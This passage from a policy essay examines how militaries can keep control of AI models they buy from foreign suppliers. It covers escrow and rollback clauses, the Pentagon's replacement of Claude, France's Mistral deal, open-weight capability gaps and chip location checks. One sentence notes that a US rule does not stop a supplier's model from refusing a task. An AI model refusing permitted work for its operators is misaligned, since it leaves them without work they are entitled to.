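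The Pentagon had advantages in replacing Claude that an ally might lack. The installed copies kept working, Anthropic offered to help with the transition, and several American rivals wanted the work. A small country whose assistant ran in one foreign supplier's cloud could be left without a working model while it arranged a replacement.

Michael himself called it a mistake that "the Pentagon was solely reliant on one model", whatever the merits of the dispute. He pointed out that any supplier can fall behind its rivals, so the military would need alternatives even if it got on well with all of them.

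### Contract terms that secure these powers

Britain has some of the most detailed published policy on these terms. JSP 936, the defence ministry's AI directive, says contracts "should consider" support throughout the system's life, including access to data, algorithms and the resulting models. It also calls for clear ownership of intellectual property. The wording gives the official who negotiates the contract a good deal of discretion. According to the CSIS paper, Britain has yet to write standard clauses to put the policy into practice.

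In escrow, a neutral party holds copies of the model's weights and data. A copy is of little use if it is two versions old or nobody has tried to run it, so the contract should require a new deposit with each version and a yearly test in which the ministry's engineers start the model without help. It should also make a foreign government's order to stop supply grounds for releasing the copy. This may not be enough for closed American weights, because the June 2026 export order covered transfers within a country. An escrow company in Warsaw might have needed an American licence to hand the weights to the Polish ministry, so the ministry would be safer holding the copy itself from the start.

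Goussac and Boulanin emphasise that the contract determines what a supplier must prove as well as what it must deliver. They want militaries to write testable requirements. A clause requiring that the ministry's own staff be able to restore the previous version within an hour, and demonstrate this twice a year, is much clearer than a promise to "support rollback", which is hard to enforce. They also want states to have their own capacity to test suppliers' claims. Britain has begun to build this capacity with the AI Model Arena, which evaluates models in realistic missions and under attack, but according to the CSIS paper it is still a pilot without permanent funding.

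International law gives states another reason to keep control of a model after delivery. States that have joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions must review whether new weapons are lawful. In the Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* (2026), Anke Allenhöfer, a lawyer at a defence technology company, argues that a large enough change to an AI system requires a new review. She proposes that supply contracts require the maker to take part in repeated reviews, accept change requests and carry out the changes required. Under such a contract, the ministry could demand retraining from the drone's maker even if the maker would rather sell it a new model.

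The United States has gone furthest in restricting unwanted changes. Constantin reports that a presidential memorandum in June barred suppliers from disabling, degrading or modifying a model that troops depend on without prior government approval. The Pentagon will presumably enforce this through its contracts, since such a memorandum directs agencies, not companies. The rule helps the government freeze a model, but it does not require a supplier to build a better version or to stop the model from refusing a task.

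| Contract term | What it should secure | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| Escrow | A current, tested copy of the weights, data and settings | CSIS proposal for Britain |
| Freeze and rollback | The right to keep or restore any accepted version | The American memorandum bars unapproved changes |
| Notice | Advance warning of changes to the weights, filters or instructions, and of withdrawal | CSIS proposes minimum periods for withdrawal and material changes |
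| Audit | Logs, training records and freedom to run the ministry's own tests | JSP 936 requires monitoring; Goussac and Boulanin want independent testing |
| Data and derived models | Ownership of requests, examples, test results and adapters | JSP 936 states the general aim; the standard clauses are missing |
| Change requests | The supplier must retrain or modify the model when a review requires it | Lieber Institute proposal |
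| Portability | Export tools, common interfaces and instructions for running the model elsewhere | CSIS proposal for Britain |

The EU's AI Act requires some developers to document and test their systems, but it does not cover systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. A European ministry that wants test records for such a system has to require them in the contract.

These terms also cost money, because a supplier that hands over its weights risks losing its most valuable asset and will charge for that risk or refuse. The CSIS paper warns that demands for intellectual property could harm small companies whose business depends on keeping it. A ministry could reduce the price by asking only for the right to run and retrain a model for its own forces, not to sell it.

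### What France and Germany have secured

France's framework agreement with Mistral provides two of the three powers, freezing and changing a model. Because the models run on French infrastructure, the armed forces should be able to keep a version running if Mistral withdraws its service, as long as the licence lasts. They can also change a model's behaviour by fine-tuning it on defence data, at least with Mistral's help. It is unclear from the published descriptions who owns the resulting weights, or whether French officials could retrain the models without the company.

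The agreement does less to help France replace Mistral. France has no comparable domestic supplier, so after a dispute like the Pentagon's it would have to choose between a foreign closed model and an open-weight one. An agreement with a preferred domestic supplier may also make switching harder if every ministry program comes to depend on that supplier's formats.

In April 2026, Germany's armed forces ruled out Palantir for a military cloud and AI project. Palantir mainly sells software that connects models to an army's data and users, and this software can be harder to replace than the models. The Pentagon's Maven system and other Palantir work had moved off Claude months before the rest of the Pentagon's work was due to do so, but the Pentagon still depended on Palantir. Excluding Palantir early spares Germany that dependence, but it does not yet give the German forces a working system.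 If a European company supplies the same kind of software on closed terms, a later German government could find that company just as hard to replace.

### The price of excluding the best models

A state that excludes closed foreign models has to use weaker models. The researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated the gap in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), using benchmark scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In cybersecurity, Epoch AI put the gap at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026).

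A ministry that refuses closed models but accepts Chinese weights therefore gives up about three months of progress, and one that accepts only American open weights gives up about six. These delays are short by the standards of military procurement. Britain used to take an average of 6.5 years to award contracts worth more than £20 million, and even its new fast route for software and AI is meant to take three months.

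Raschka's figures also help estimate how much a frozen model is worth. If the best open-weight model is three months behind the best closed one, a closed model that a ministry froze at release would be no better than a free open-weight model after about three months, and no better than the best American open-weight model after about six. This assumes that progress continues at a similar pace and that benchmark scores reflect military usefulness. If so, a ministry has little reason to pay a high price for permanent custody of a closed model it cannot update, and the right to replace it with newer models may be worth more.

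European developers are still behind, although it is hard to say by how much. Kimi leads the open-weight models, including Mistral's Large 4, so a ministry that accepts only European open-weight models must be more than three months behind the best closed models.

How much a delay matters depends on the task. A model from last spring may still summarise patrol reports well. A six-month gap could do much more harm to a team defending a military network, because an attacker with the newer model may find flaws that the team's model misses. These benchmarks do not apply to the drone's recognition model, which a good supply of recent images would probably help more than a better general-purpose model would.

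The ministry could therefore use the strongest available model for tasks it can do without, and keep a tested open-weight model on its own servers for essential ones. Officers would have to use the reserve model regularly, because those who have never used it will be slow with it in a crisis.

### Chips and cloud hosting

Even a country that has its own model usually runs it on foreign hardware. The American company Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, with memory mostly from South Korea. Mistral announced in 2025 that it would build its own computing service with 18,000 Nvidia chips. The French defence ministry chose the American company Hewlett Packard Enterprise and the French operator Orange for Asgard, a supercomputer for classified AI work.

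Depending on foreign chips is less dangerous in the short term than depending on a foreign cloud, because chips in an air-gapped data centre keep working if the seller's government bans further exports. The ministry then has a few years before failures and rising demand leave it short of chips, although it may not be able to add capacity or train a successor model. Allies have reason to take this risk seriously, since a rule the United States issued in January 2025 would have capped sales of advanced chips to most countries, including Poland. A new administration dropped the rule that May.

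A cloud operator can act much faster. If the brigade runs a French model in an American company's cloud, the company can end the service without changing the model. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together held about 70 per cent of the European cloud market in 2025, and European providers about 15 per cent, according to Synergy Research Group. To move to another provider, the brigade would need spare chips as well as a copy of the weights, and in a crisis that affected all of Europe, many other customers would want those chips too.

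The Chip Security Act, introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, could make AI chips easier to control from a distance. It would have the Commerce Department require location checks on advanced AI chips that come under export controls, and study further mechanisms, including ways to change how illegally acquired chips work. The bill aims to stop smuggling to China, but an allied army would presumably receive the same chips.

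One way to check a chip's location is to measure how long it takes to answer a message from a server in a known place. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional software that estimates location from such delays. The software does not disable chips, and Nvidia has said that its chips do not and should not contain kill switches. But a later rule could require chips to pass the location check in order to work.

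That would be a serious problem for air-gapped systems, because a chip with no outside connection cannot answer the message. A ministry would need an exemption, an on-site inspection, or a connection it had deliberately avoided. Its server purchase contract should therefore state that the chips will keep working without any outside check, and its engineers should test this by leaving a server disconnected for several months before the brigade relies on it.
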